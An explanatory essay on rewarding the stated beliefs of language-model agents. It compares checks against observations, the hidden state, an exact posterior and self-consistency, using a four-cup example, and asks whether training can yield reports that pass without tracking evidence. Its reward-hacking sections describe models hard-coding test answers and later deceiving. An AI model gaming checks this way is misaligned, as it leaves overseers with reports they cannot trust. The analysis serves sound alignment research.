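# Can an agent rewarded for consistent beliefs learn to pass the check without tracking the world?

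## Agents that state what they believe, and why their beliefs are rewarded

A language-model agent is a language model that acts in an environment over many turns. At each turn it reads what the environment returns, writes some text, and issues a command, such as a web search, a move in a game, or an edit to a file. It usually sees only part of what matters. For example, it can't see what is in a closed drawer. Some developers therefore have the agent write down what it believes about its surroundings before each action. Some also reward the agent during training when its statement passes a check. But a statement can pass either because it follows the evidence or because statements of that kind pass whatever the evidence is, and the score may be the same in both cases.

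### Four cups

*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on a task small enough to work through by hand. A red cylinder is under one of four cups. The agent lifts cups one at a time and chooses when to name the cup with the red cylinder. If it has found a green cylinder under cup 1 and nothing under cup 3, the red cylinder must be under cup 2 or cup 4.

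The cylinder's position is the hidden state. Each lift yields an observation, and the history is the record of all lifts and observations so far. The task is partially observable because no single observation is guaranteed to reveal the hidden state. The standard mathematical model of such tasks is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which specifies how the state changes, what the agent observes of it, and what earns reward.

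The posterior is the probability that the evidence so far gives to each possible hidden state. Bayes' rule supplies it:

posterior of a cup ∝ prior of that cup × probability of everything observed so far, if the cylinder were under that cup

In the cup task, the cylinder's position determines every observation, so the second factor is either one or zero. When the cylinder is not under a lifted cup, that cup's probability falls to zero, and the probabilities of the remaining cups rise to make up the difference.

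| | Cup 1 | Cup 2 | Cup 3 | Cup 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any lift | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| After lifting cup 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| After lifting cups 1 and 3 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

*Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to objects in a simulated house, with cupboards and drawers in place of cups.

The posterior matters because it holds everything in the history that is useful for choosing the next action. An agent that had the posterior and a count of the steps left would lose nothing by forgetting the order of its lifts. The posterior also shows when to stop. When two cups remain at one half each, an answer is right half the time, while lifting either cup shows which answer is right. Kumar and colleagues separate actions that gather information from actions that advance the goal, using the example of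 a car about to change lanes with an unchecked blind spot. A simulation of the lane change may happen to produce only safe futures, but a belief that marks the blind spot as unknown gives the driver a reason to look first.

### Writing the belief down

Most agents choose an action from their history without first stating what they believe about the world. *Rewarding Beliefs, Not Actions* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits each turn into a belief, a short piece of reasoning and an action, in that order. In the cup task, Sin and colleagues' agents write a line such as "Possible: cups 2, 4" before they act. This text is the agent's stated belief, or its report.

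A stated belief is text that a model produces, and it may not match the posterior, which is calculated from the evidence. Tang and colleagues use a set of claims, each either true or false, that approximates the state of the environment, and they say explicitly that this is not a Bayesian posterior.

The stated belief often doubles as the agent's memory. The prompts that Tang and colleagues use keep only the two most recent actions and drop earlier observations, on the ground that the previous belief already summarises them. An error in the belief can therefore carry over into the next turn. Tang and colleagues describe an agent that believes a key is in a certain box. The agent opens the box and finds it empty, but it doesn't update its belief and keeps returning to the box. They call a growing mismatch of this kind belief drift.

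Writing a belief seems to help even when nobody scores it. Sin and colleagues found that untrained models were more accurate with a belief line than without one in eight of nine settings, by 3.8 percentage points on average. Tang and colleagues raised the success rate on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, from 60.9% to 78.1% by adding the belief format to an otherwise ordinary training run. Kumar and colleagues improved the performance of untrained models by letting them query a belief that a hand-written program kept up to date. That result is evidence that an accurate belief is useful to a model, but it is little evidence about whether models write accurate ones.

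### What a reward at the end can teach

Reinforcement learning improves a model by letting it attempt a task many times. Each complete attempt is called an episode. When an episode ends, the environment returns a reward, which in the simplest case is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An update then makes the text from better episodes more likely and the text from worse ones less likely. An episode counts as better or worse relative to comparable episodes, because a reward of 1 carries no information on a task the model always solves. The episode's advantage is the amount by which its reward exceeds theirs.

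Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems, takes its standard from a group of attempts at the same task:

advantage = (reward of this episode − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Some versions skip the division. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) sampled 16 answers per question and rewarded correct final answers in the required format. Accuracy on a competition mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the method as fast becoming the standard for training agents too.

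When the only reward comes at the end of an episode, every word the model wrote in that episode gets the same advantage. In the cups example, suppose the model lifts cups 1 and 3 in each of 16 episodes. In eight of them, it then lifts a third cup and answers correctly. In the other eight, it guesses between cups 2 and 4 and is right four times. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43.

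| After lifting cups 1 and 3 | Episodes | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifts a third cup, then answers | 8 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Guesses, and is right | 4 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Guesses, and is wrong | 4 | 0 | −1.73 |

The lucky guesses earn exactly as much as the answers backed by evidence. All 16 episodes share the same first two lifts, which count as good moves in twelve episodes and bad moves in four, even though the lifts themselves don't cause the difference.

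With a final reward, guessing has an average advantage of about −0.58 across the group and looking further has about +0.58, so with enough episodes the update discourages guessing. The difficulty is getting enough episodes that show this difference. If the agent guesses in all 16 attempts, the advantages depend only on which cup it happened to name. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

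Longer tasks make this worse. Working out which decision deserves the credit for an outcome is called credit assignment, and Zhang (2026) surveys 69 papers on it in *From Reasoning to Agentic*. Agent episodes commonly run from 10 to 100 turns or more. In one software-engineering setup that Zhang cites, the average was about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). One bad command at turn 3 can make an episode fail, and dozens of sensible commands after it then receive the same penalty. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about GRPO, which separates successful episodes from failed ones but does not distinguish between the decisions inside an episode.

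How much an agent loses by training on the final reward alone varies a good deal. Sin and colleagues trained three vision-language models this way with GRPO, in short runs on hard visual puzzles, and average accuracy over nine settings fell by 1.0 point. After 50 updates, between 18.8% and 53.1% of their groups contained no successful episode and so gave no signal. On ALFWorld, Tang and colleagues report 72.8% success for GRPO with the same kind of reward, against 4.1% for the untrained model. A final reward can evidently improve an agent a great deal when enough attempts succeed, but it works poorly when success is rare or comes largely by chance.

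### Paying for the belief

One remedy is to score something the agent does before the task ends. *DeepSeekMath* had already tried this on mathematics, using a second model to score each step of the reasoning, and this worked better than scoring the whole answer. A reward like this, added to the task reward and based on something other than success at the task, is called an auxiliary reward. A belief reward is an auxiliary reward that scores the agent's stated belief.

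Tang and colleagues reward stated beliefs because of a problem they call credit drift. In some episodes the agent succeeds despite acting on a false belief about its surroundings, and training on the outcome then reinforces the false belief along with the action. Their reward for each step is the task reward plus a small weight times a score for the belief. The score comes from a check, a procedure that compares the stated belief with something else, in this case the next observation. Other checks use the true hidden state or the posterior.

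In the cup task, a check against the posterior would give "Possible: cups 2, 4" a high score right after the second lift. The score would not depend on where the cylinder turned out to be or on whether the agent later guessed well. The check would also distinguish between episodes in a group where every final answer was wrong, which a final reward cannot do.

The results so far give developers some reason to use belief rewards, though less than the headline figures suggest. Tang and colleagues' full method succeeds on 93.2% of ALFWorld tasks, 20.4 points above GRPO. But when they add its parts one at a time, most of the gain comes from the belief format and from a finer comparison of steps that share the same stated belief. Those two parts bring success to 93.0%, and adding the belief reward raises it to 96.9%. That 3.9-point increase is about the size of the standard deviation across repeated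 runs of the full method (4.1 points).

Sin and colleagues made a second comparison using PPO, an older training algorithm that relies on a learned estimate of future reward. With the final reward alone, accuracy fell 5.1 points below the untrained models on average. When the agent also wrote beliefs and a language model scored them at every turn, accuracy rose 7.9 points above the untrained models. Writing a belief accounts for some of that gap, but they attribute most of it to the added reward. Their own method did better still in most settings. It computes the posterior and uses it to score the agent's action. It does not use the written belief, so a developer can train on the posterior without rewarding statements about it.

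### Reward hacking

Rewarding an agent for its statements can lead to reward hacking, as in other reinforcement learning. Reward hacking means scoring high on the reward as written without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) lists some well-known cases, including an agent in a racing game that circles to collect points and never finishes the race, and language models that hard-code the answers needed to pass a program's tests.

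Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, explain the mechanism by distinguishing the true objective, which nobody can measure directly, from the proxy that training uses in its place. Because the proxy keeps only part of what matters, many behaviours receive the same score. For example, a checker that reads only the final answer cannot distinguish a sound deduction from a guess with an invented justification. Training then shifts towards whichever high-scoring behaviour is easier to produce. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

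Wang and colleagues reserve the term for cases where the true objective gets worse as the proxy improves. The wider definition above is more useful for belief rewards. An agent might write empty reports and still complete its tasks as well as before, because it bases its actions on the history and ignores the reports. The reports would still mislead anyone who relied on them to learn what the agent had found out.

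Reward hacking was a known problem well before belief rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* avoided learned reward models for its reasoning tasks because its developers had seen such models lead to reward hacking in large training runs. A check against an observation or a posterior seems harder to exploit than a learned model of human preferences, but it also reduces a whole report to one number.

### The question

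Can a report earn the belief reward without tracking the world, that is, without changing as the evidence changes? If so, would training produce such a report?

Whether a report can pass the check without tracking the world depends on the check, and often the formula is enough to settle it. Suppose a check only deducts marks for false claims. The sentence "the cylinder is under one of the four cups" is true before the first lift and after every later one, so it would always get full marks without giving the reader any information. Training may still never arrive at that sentence, because GRPO can only reinforce text that the model has sampled, and only when that text scores above the rest of its group.

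A belief reward scores a line of text, which can follow the evidence or fail to, whatever happens inside the model that wrote it. Both halves of the question can therefore be answered without deciding whether language models have beliefs. There are reasons to doubt that they hold anything like a posterior. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) points out that two histories with the same posterior can lead a language model to very different actions when the wording differs. For example, a model might act differently after reading that cup 3 was lifted before cup 1, even though the order doesn't change where the cylinder might be. The paper proposes having a separate program compute the posterior and give it to the model.

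An agent does not need to intend to deceive anyone either. It could come to write empty reports simply because they score slightly better than the alternatives. The training update computes an advantage from the scores and makes high-scoring text more likely, and the calculation does not include whether a reader would be misled. The racing agent, for example, had no view about its designers. However, Wang and colleagues review evidence that models which learn to exploit rewards can go on to deceive in other settings, which would make empty reports more worrying where they occur.

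## What a stated belief can be checked against

Developers can compare a stated belief with four things: what the agent observes next, the true hidden state, the posterior, or the other reports that the same model writes in the same situation. The choice decides which reports earn the reward, and three reports from the cup task are enough to show most of the differences. As before, the agent has lifted cups 1 and 3, which leaves cups 2 and 4 equally likely. Before its next action the agent might write:

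- "2 or 4", which is exactly what the evidence supports
- "4", a guess that is right half the time
- "any cup", which is true but leaves out what the two lifts showed

### The next observation

Tang and colleagues call their method ReBel, short for "Reward Belief". The belief (b), the reasoning (z) and the action (a) in each turn can all depend on the history h and on whatever the agent has already written in that turn:

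P(b, z, a | h) = P(b | h) × P(z | h, b) × P(a | h, b, z)

This is the chain rule of probability, so it doesn't limit what the agent can do. It helps in practice because the belief becomes a separate block of text that the training code can find and score.

Scoring uses a fixed list of K claims about the task, such as "the mug is on countertop 2". The belief marks each claim true or false. The agent then acts, and the environment returns the next observation. For claim k, the observability mask m_k is 1 if that observation can confirm or refute the claim and 0 if it can't. The indicator C_k is 1 if the observation supports what the belief said about the claim and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is the share of checkable claims that the observation supports:

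consistency reward = (m₁C₁ + … + m_K C_K) ÷ (m₁ + … + m_K)

If the list has ten claims, and the next observation bears on four of them and supports three, the reward is 0.75. The other six don't count at this step, but ReBel keeps a buffer of those the agent marked true and scores them when evidence arrives.

The paper treats an observation that bears on none of the agent's claims in two different ways. In the main text the reward is undefined, so the agent loses nothing for claims nobody could have tested. In the appendix the denominator is never less than 1, so the step scores zero, the same as a step on which every checkable claim was wrong. An agent trained with the appendix version would have some reason to choose actions whose results bear on its claims.

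Under ReBel's prompt, the agent reports not only yes/no claims but also the current phase of the task and a prediction of what it will see after its action. On the project page, Tang and colleagues divide the belief reward into three matching parts, which cover the locations and states of objects, the task phase, and keywords in the expected observation. The paper's formula does not show how these parts combine.

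In one episode that Tang and colleagues print in full, only part of the agent's report tracks the world. The trained agent has to put a clean mug in a coffee machine, and it succeeds in eight steps. Its belief correctly places the mug on countertop 2 and then in the agent's hand, and it keeps a correct list of the places visited. But before walking to the coffee machine, the agent predicts that it will see an apple, bread, butter knives, an egg, forks and mugs there. It sees nothing when it arrives, yet its next two beliefs predict the same list. Apples, bread, forks and mugs also appear in its predictions for both countertops and the sink, so this looks like a stock list for any kitchen surface. This is a single episode, and the printout doesn't give the reward for each prediction, so it can't show whether training encouraged the stock list or merely failed to remove it.

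In the cup task, suppose the agent next lifts cup 2, which settles where the cylinder is. If the check treats each report as one claim, "2 or 4" and "any cup" both score 1 whatever is under the cup. "4" scores 1 if cup 2 is empty and 0 if it isn't, or ½ on average. This version of the check discourages guessing "4", but it rewards the uninformative "any cup" as much as the justified "2 or 4".

ReBel's format has no "or", however. It would need four claims of the form "the cylinder is under cup k", each marked true or false. The nearest thing to "2 or 4" marks two of them true, and one of those must be wrong. Once the lift has settled all four claims:

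| Report | Claims marked true | Score if under cup 2 | Score if under cup 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "2 or 4" | 2 and 4 | ¾ | ¾ | ¾ |
| "4" | 4 | ½ | 1 | ¾ |
| "any cup" | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ |

Now the vague report does badly, but the justified report does no better on average than the guess. Part of the appendix also lets a claim take the value "unknown". That would describe cups 2 and 4 accurately, but it wouldn't help the agent, because the formula counts a claim as supported only if its value matches what the observation shows. An agent that marked cups 1 and 3 false and cups 2 and 4 unknown would score ½.

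The effect on training also depends on which steps ReBel compares. To calculate a step's advantage, ReBel takes the discounted sum of rewards from that step onwards and compares it only with the sums for steps where the agent stated the same belief. If a certain belief always scores 1, every step in its comparison group gets the same 1, and the score cancels out. The belief therefore gains no direct advantage from passing, although its score still raises the returns of earlier steps. This follows from the formula, but the paper does not test it. So training need not push the agent towards a loophole in ReBel's check as strongly as the score alone would suggest.

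### The true hidden state

A simulator keeps a record of where everything is, so a developer can compare the agent's report with the truth instead of waiting for an observation. Free-text reports are hard to compare with this record using fixed rules, so developers often use a judge, a language model that reads both and returns a score.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VAGEN*, train agents that see their surroundings as images. The tasks include Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets), finding objects in a simulated building, and moving objects with a robot arm. At every turn the agent describes the current state, reasons about what to do, and predicts the next state. Its belief reward scores both statements:

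belief reward = β_s × match(description, true current state) + β_w × match(prediction, true next state)

Each weight is 0.5. For Sokoban, the record used in the comparison holds the positions of the player, boxes and targets. For navigation, it holds the distance and direction of each object from the player. The judge either decides directly whether the statement matches the record, or extracts positions from the statement for a program to compare. One measure for that comparison is the F1 score, which combines the share of reported items that are correct with the share of correct items that the agent reported. The first version of VAGEN's reward replaced the judge with CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits an image, but CLIP was not sensitive enough to small spatial differences.

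VAGEN adds the belief reward to a reward for correct formatting and to the task reward. For most of its tasks, the task reward is either zero or a fixed amount such as 10. The agent can earn at most 1 per turn for its description and prediction together, so ten turns of perfect statements would earn it as much as completing a task worth 10, before any discounting. This makes the belief reward a large incentive in long episodes.

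Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-BRACE*, go further and give the belief its own model. A belief model reads the goal, the previous belief and the new observation, and writes an updated list of claims. A policy model then chooses the action from the goal, that list and the current observation, without seeing the rest of the history. Each claim carries one of seven labels: confirmed, almost certain, probable, possible, unlikely, doubtful or unknown. The policy model earns only the task reward. The belief model earns:

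belief reward = format × ¼ × (state tracking + state correctness + label diversity + discounted success)

The format term works as a gate. A belief that breaks the required layout gets zero for everything, however accurate it is.

State tracking measures whether the belief model took in the latest observation. The judge reads the previous belief, the new observation and the new belief, and counts facts:

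state tracking = [new facts captured ÷ (captured + missed)] × [1 − stale claims ÷ all claims]

A stale claim is one that the observation contradicts but the belief model left unchanged. If an observation reveals two new facts, and a belief of four claims captures one of them and contains one stale claim, the score is ½ × ¾, or 0.375. The score doesn't use the hidden state. The belief model also writes its belief after reading the observation, whereas ReBel's agent writes the belief to be checked before reading it.

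State correctness is the term that uses the hidden state. The judge extracts each claim and its label and compares them with the true state:

state correctness = (correct + ½ × partly correct) ÷ (correct + partly correct + incorrect)

The count leaves out claims that the true state cannot settle. A true claim with a badly wrong label is partly correct, and a false claim is incorrect whatever its label. An agent therefore gets no credit for stating its uncertainty about a claim that turns out to be false. "It is possible that the cylinder is under cup 2" is a fair statement after two lifts, but if the cylinder is under cup 4, it counts against the report as much as "it is confirmed that the cylinder is under cup 2".

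The labels also cause a problem for the judge. Under its instructions, for example, "certain" is a bad label for something the evidence makes only probable. But the prompt for this term contains only the true state and the claims, not the agent's observations, so the judge can't reliably tell whether a claim marked "certain" was a deduction or a guess. The instructions also treat "unknown" as a bad label for anything directly observable in the true state, which could include an object in a drawer the agent hasn't opened.

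Label diversity is the entropy of the labels, scaled to run from 0 to 1. It is highest when the claims are spread evenly over the seven labels and zero when every claim has the same label. Singh and colleagues include it to keep the belief model from giving every claim the same level of certainty. The term depends only on the mix of labels, so it can conflict with accuracy. When an agent has seen everything relevant to its goal, the right label for every claim is "confirmed", which scores zero for diversity.

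The last term, discounted success, is γᵗ if the episode succeeds and 0 if it fails, where γ is the discount factor and t is the step number. It gives the same reward to every belief written at the same step of a successful episode, whether or not the belief helped the policy model complete the task. So although Agent-BRACE is one of the systems that check beliefs against the hidden state, only one of the four terms in the average does so.

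### The exact posterior

Sin and colleagues object to judges of this kind because a judge can know the answer without knowing what the agent had reason to believe. Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Beliefs (RLVB), replaces the true state with the posterior, which their simulators compute before every turn. After the two lifts, the posterior is the same whether the cylinder is under cup 2 or cup 4.

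The main part of the reward, the action term, compares the agent's action with the choices of a "teacher", which is a program that calculates what to do from the posterior. The calculation has three stages:

1. The value of giving an answer now is the logarithm of its estimated chance of being right, with a small discount for time already used. The estimate draws on how often the agent's own answers have been right.
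2. The value of gathering more evidence is an average over the observations that might come back. For each one, the teacher works out the value of the best choice that would follow, looking a set number of steps ahead.
3. The teacher turns these values into probabilities. The further the best answer exceeds the best evidence-gathering action in value, the more likely the teacher is to answer.

The reward is then:

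action term = log π*(action | posterior)

where π* is the teacher's probability for the action that the agent took. After two lifts, the teacher puts nearly all its probability on lifting cup 2 or cup 4. In the scores that Sin and colleagues print for this case, lifting cup 2 earns 0.00 and answering "4" earns −7.42, even if the cylinder is under cup 4. (The scores seem to count from the teacher's best action, since two equally good lifts would otherwise each earn log ½, or −0.69. A shift like this has no effect on training, because RLVB only compares turns that follow the same history.)

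By design, answering too early incurs a very large penalty, while lifting one cup more than necessary incurs only one step's time discount. Another rule prevents the update from reinforcing a turn if the teacher assigns its action less than a twentieth of the probability of the teacher's best action.

RLVB also has an optional belief term, which scores the written line directly. Sin and colleagues leave it out of their main version and use it in variants. It reads the line as giving equal probability to every answer it names, and combines three scores:

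belief term = decision score + η × (log score + width penalty)

To compute the log score, the program multiplies each possible answer's posterior probability by the logarithm of the probability the line gives that answer, then adds up the results. If the line leaves out an answer, the logarithm would be negative infinity, so the formula uses a fixed penalty −m instead. The width penalty is −m times the share of the named answers that the evidence has excluded. For the decision score, the program works out what the teacher would do if the line were the posterior, then takes the log probability of that action under the real posterior.

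The totals that Sin and colleagues print for the three reports are −0.07, −9.92 and −2.64. All three fit the formula if η is 0.1 and m is 50, which gives this breakdown:

| Report | Decision score | Log score | Width penalty | Belief term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "2 or 4" | 0 | −0.69 | 0 | −0.07 |
| "4" | −7.42 | −25 | 0 | −9.92 |
| "any cup" | 0 | −1.39 | −25 | −2.64 |

The log score alone would barely distinguish the justified report from the vague one, with a gap of 0.69, while the guess would be more than 24 points behind. An agent unsure of what it had ruled out would do well to name every cup, which is why Sin and colleagues expect an agent trained on the log score alone to learn to hedge. The decision score does not separate the justified report from the vague one, because both "2 or 4" and "any cup" imply that the agent should lift another cup. Only the width penalty substantially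 lowers the score of a vague report.

### A lucky guess

For comparison, Sin and colleagues use a judge that scores a report by the share of its claims that are true. The report "2 or 4" names two cups, one of which is right, so it scores ½. The table compares this judge with the posterior check. Its first two columns run from 0 to 1, and the last uses the logarithmic scale of the belief term.

| Report | Judge, if the cylinder is under cup 4 | Judge, if it is under cup 2 | Posterior check, in either case |
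|---|---|---|---|
| "2 or 4" | ½ | ½ | −0.07 |
| "4" | 1 | 0 | −9.92 |
| "any cup" | ¼ | ¼ | −2.64 |

When the cylinder is under cup 4, the judge scores the unsupported "4" twice as high as the justified "2 or 4". The posterior check depends only on the lifts, so it scores "2 or 4" much higher than "4" whether the cylinder is under cup 2 or cup 4.

This is a real fault in the judge's score, but it doesn't mean that training with a judge always encourages guessing. In the other half of episodes the cylinder is under cup 2 and "4" scores nothing, so its average is ½, the same as for "2 or 4". Under this formula, neither guessing nor reporting the evidence accurately scores higher in the long run. But the cylinder is normally under the same cup in all attempts at the same puzzle, so a guess that happens to be right gets a positive advantage within that group, and it takes other puzzles to cancel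 the effect.

Other ways of scoring against the truth give different averages. If a developer applied VAGEN's F1 measure to the sets of cups, "2 or 4" would get about 0.67 every time, "any cup" would get 0.4, and "4" would still average 0.5. The justified report would then have the highest average over many episodes, though "4" would still score higher in half of them. Under the log score, "2 or 4" would get −0.69 wherever the cylinder was, and "4" would get 0 or −50, for an average of −25. The posterior check gives these same log scores, −0.69 and −25, because the posterior's log score is by definition the average over where the cylinder might be.

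Choosing what to compare a stated belief against is therefore separate from choosing the scoring formula. A developer who knows only the true state can still pick a formula that makes honest reporting the best policy on average. Scoring against the posterior also removes luck from each score, which matters a good deal when an agent learns from a limited number of episodes.

### The model's own other answers

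Sometimes a developer has no simulator to consult and no observation that would settle the claims. It is still possible to sample several reports from the model after the same history and reward agreement between them. This is a consensus reward, and the simplest version is a majority vote:

consensus reward = 1 if the report matches the most common report in the sample, and 0 if it doesn't

None of ReBel, VAGEN, Agent-BRACE and RLVB rewards agreement among a model's sampled belief reports. Such a reward could favor correct reports because there are usually many ways to be wrong, so wrong answers may differ from each other while right ones agree. That works only if the model's errors vary from one sample to the next. If the model habitually assumes that hidden objects are under the last cup, most of its reports will repeat the same error.

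The scores of the three cup reports can't be worked out from the evidence, because they depend on the other reports in the sample. If nine of 16 sampled reports read "2 or 4", those nine get 1 and the other seven get 0. If nine read "any cup" instead, a report of "2 or 4" gets 0. The two lifts affect the reward only by affecting what the model tends to write. Training on the reward also changes what the model tends to write, so the reports can converge on a single answer.

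With open-ended text, the developer also needs a rule for when two reports match. "Cup 2 or cup 4" and "not under 1 or 3" mean the same thing here, but a string comparison would count them as different.

### What each check needs

The four checks differ greatly in what the developer must provide. A next-observation check can run wherever observations can be read by rule, but someone has to list the claims and decide which observations bear on each. A truth check needs access to the simulator's records and usually a judge. The posterior is the hardest to provide, because the developer must know how likely each hidden state was at the start and how likely each observation is in each state. Sin and colleagues can compute the posterior for their puzzles, but not for the simulated kitchen tasks they also use to test their agents. A computed posterior is exact only for the probabilities built into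 the simulator. If those are wrong for the setting where the agent will work, the check will penalise some well-founded reports.

The agent's influence over the standard varies just as much. Under ReBel's check, the agent's choice of action determines which claims are tested. Lifting cup 1 again, for example, would test only what the agent already knows. The hidden state is harder to exploit, because an agent in Sokoban can move the boxes but can't make the simulator record the wrong positions. When a judge does the checking, the agent writes the text that the judge reads, so its wording might affect the verdict even when the facts stay the same.

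With RLVB, the agent's earlier actions determine how much evidence there is, but the posterior is fixed by the time the agent states a belief, and every stated belief sampled at that point is checked against the same posterior. The teacher is slightly less independent of the agent because its estimates use the agent's own record of right and wrong answers, and a consensus reward has no independent standard.

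| Compared with | Used in | What the developer needs | How far the agent influences the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next observation | ReBel | A list of claims, and a rule for which observations settle them | A good deal: its action decides which claims face a test |
| True hidden state | VAGEN; one term of Agent-BRACE | A simulator that exposes its state, and usually a judge | Little: it can change the state but not the record, though its wording may affect the judge |
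| Exact posterior | RLVB | A simulator with known starting probabilities and known rules for what each action reveals | Only through earlier actions: the posterior is fixed when it writes |
| The model's other answers | None of these four systems | Several samples, and a rule for when two reports match | Completely: the standard consists of its own reports |

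## Passing a check and tracking the world

A high score from a check means that a report has some particular property, such as agreeing with the next observation. The developer may care about a different property. Five properties are easy to confuse, and a report can have each of them without the next:

- A report is internally consistent if all its claims can be true together. "The cylinder is under cup 4 and nowhere else" is consistent, but lifting cup 4 may show that it is empty.
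- A report is confirmed if later observations agree with it, which can happen to a false report when the observations mislead. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a vault whose camera may go on showing a diamond after someone has swapped it for a fake. "The diamond is on the pedestal" would agree with every frame.
- A report is true if it matches the hidden state. After lifts of cups 1 and 3, the guess "4" may turn out to be true, although nothing in the evidence favours cup 4 over cup 2.
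- A report is calibrated to the evidence if its probabilities match the posterior, as "2 or 4" does here. An agent can write this line and then answer "4" anyway, which Sin and colleagues often saw untrained models do.
- A report is used if the agent's choice of action depends on it. Use doesn't bring the other properties with it: an agent that keeps searching an empty box for a key may be acting on exactly what it wrote.

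Researchers can measure whether a model's beliefs are consistent without measuring whether they are true. In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) wrote multiple-choice questions on which every option counts as correct, and tested whether a model's belief stayed consistent as the text continued. Size alone didn't make models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics made beliefs more consistent but also increased logical failures, so one kind of consistency can improve while another gets worse.

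### What tracking requires

A developer can't tell from a single report whether an agent tracks the world, because tracking depends on how the agent's reports vary with its history. An agent that wrote "2 or 4" after every pair of lifts would be exactly right after lifting cups 1 and 3. To find the fault, the developer would have to see what it writes after lifting cups 2 and 4.

For a given claim, let p(h) be its posterior probability after history h, and let r(h) be the probability that the agent's report gives it. The reports track the claim if

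r(h′) > r(h) whenever p(h′) > p(h)

as far as the format allows. A report limited to seven certainty labels, for example, can't register every small change in the posterior. Agents can also track some claims and not others. ReBel's kitchen agent, for example, tracked the mug but not what it would see next.

An agent can track the evidence without being calibrated to it. If it reports a probability of 0.9 when the posterior is 0.6, and 0.99 when the posterior is 0.8, it is overconfident, but its reports still rise with the posterior.

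The reverse is possible only in a weaker sense of "calibrated", the usual one in forecasting. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define calibration as statistical agreement between forecasts and outcomes, and sharpness as how concentrated the forecasts are. A forecast of the temperature in Seattle on 4 July that repeats the historical record for that date is calibrated by construction, but it often lacks sharpness. The equivalent in the cup task is to give every cup a probability of ¼ throughout. These reports ignore every lift, but they match the long-run frequencies because the cylinder is under each cup a quarter of the time over many episodes. Calibration to the evidence is a stronger condition because it requires the report to match the posterior after each history.

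### The argument from what a check leaves out

There is a general reason to doubt that a belief reward will produce tracking. It has two premises:

1. A check's score depends on only some features of a report.
2. Reports that share those features get the same score.

The reward alone therefore can't favour a report that tracks the world over one that doesn't if both have the features the check scores. The exception is a check that only a report that tracks the world can pass. Philosophers would call this an underdetermination argument, because more than one kind of report can get the same score.

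Checks leave things out. ReBel doesn't check claims that the next observation doesn't settle, and RLVB's belief term treats "probably 2, possibly 4" the same as "2 or 4". But an omission matters here only if it bears on tracking the world. When a program compares the set of cups in a report with the exact posterior, most of what it leaves out is the report's wording.

The claim that matching reports get matching scores is exactly true only when a fixed formula computes the score. A judge's score may also depend on phrasing or vary from one sample to the next. These differences can break a tie, but there is no particular reason they should favour the report that tracks the world.

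Averaging over episodes is a more serious complication. A guess that ties with "2 or 4" in one episode may fail in the next. Training compares reports over many episodes, so the argument should be about reporting policies, which are rules that assign a report to each history. Two policies earn the same average reward if they match on the features that affect reward across all the training tasks. Far fewer policies can match a tracking policy across all the tasks than in a single episode.

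Some checks come close to requiring tracking. Suppose the environment lifts two cups at random and neither hides the cylinder. Six pairs of cups could remain, so an agent that always writes "2 or 4" matches the posterior one time in six, and no policy that ignores the lifts does better. An agent needs evidence to pass this check reliably, at least while it can't influence which pair remains.

The argument also covers only the consistency reward. Other things affect what a model writes, including the task reward and the habits it had before training. If an honest report and an empty one earn the same consistency reward, that reward doesn't push a model that already describes the evidence towards empty reports. Training may therefore still produce tracking, but the argument implies that it isn't guaranteed to.

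### Looking for truth through consistency

There is a proof of this kind of underdetermination in a related setting. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method meant to find knowledge in a language model without relying on what the model writes or being told which answers are right. CCS leaves the language model unchanged and fits a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes a text) and returns a probability. The probe corresponds to the reporting agent, and the loss that the fitting minimises corresponds to the check.

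The method has three steps:

1. Take a yes/no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
2. Record the model's activations for both texts. Subtract the average for all "Yes" texts from the one and the average for all "No" texts from the other, so that the probe can't simply detect which word came last.
3. Fit the probe to give each text a probability of being true, p₊ for "Yes" and p₋ for "No", with as low a loss as possible:

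loss = [p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + [min(p₊, p₋)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could satisfy it by returning 0.5 for everything, so the second term requires one of the two probabilities to be close to zero. A probe could satisfy the second term alone by returning zero for both.

Burns and colleagues expected the CCS probes to find truth because truth has consistency properties that "few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy". The probes evidently did find something related to truth. Over ten datasets and five models, they averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own preferred answers, corrected for bias towards one answer, and 83.7% for a probe fitted to the correct answers. When the prompt began with a series of wrong answers, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the CCS probe's accuracy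 did not fall.

Even with a perfect probe of this kind, swapping p₊ and p₋ on every question reverses every answer but leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss can't be used to tell a probe for truth from a probe for falsehood. Burns and colleagues scored the probe using whichever labelling was more accurate, and they describe how one could in principle choose between the two.

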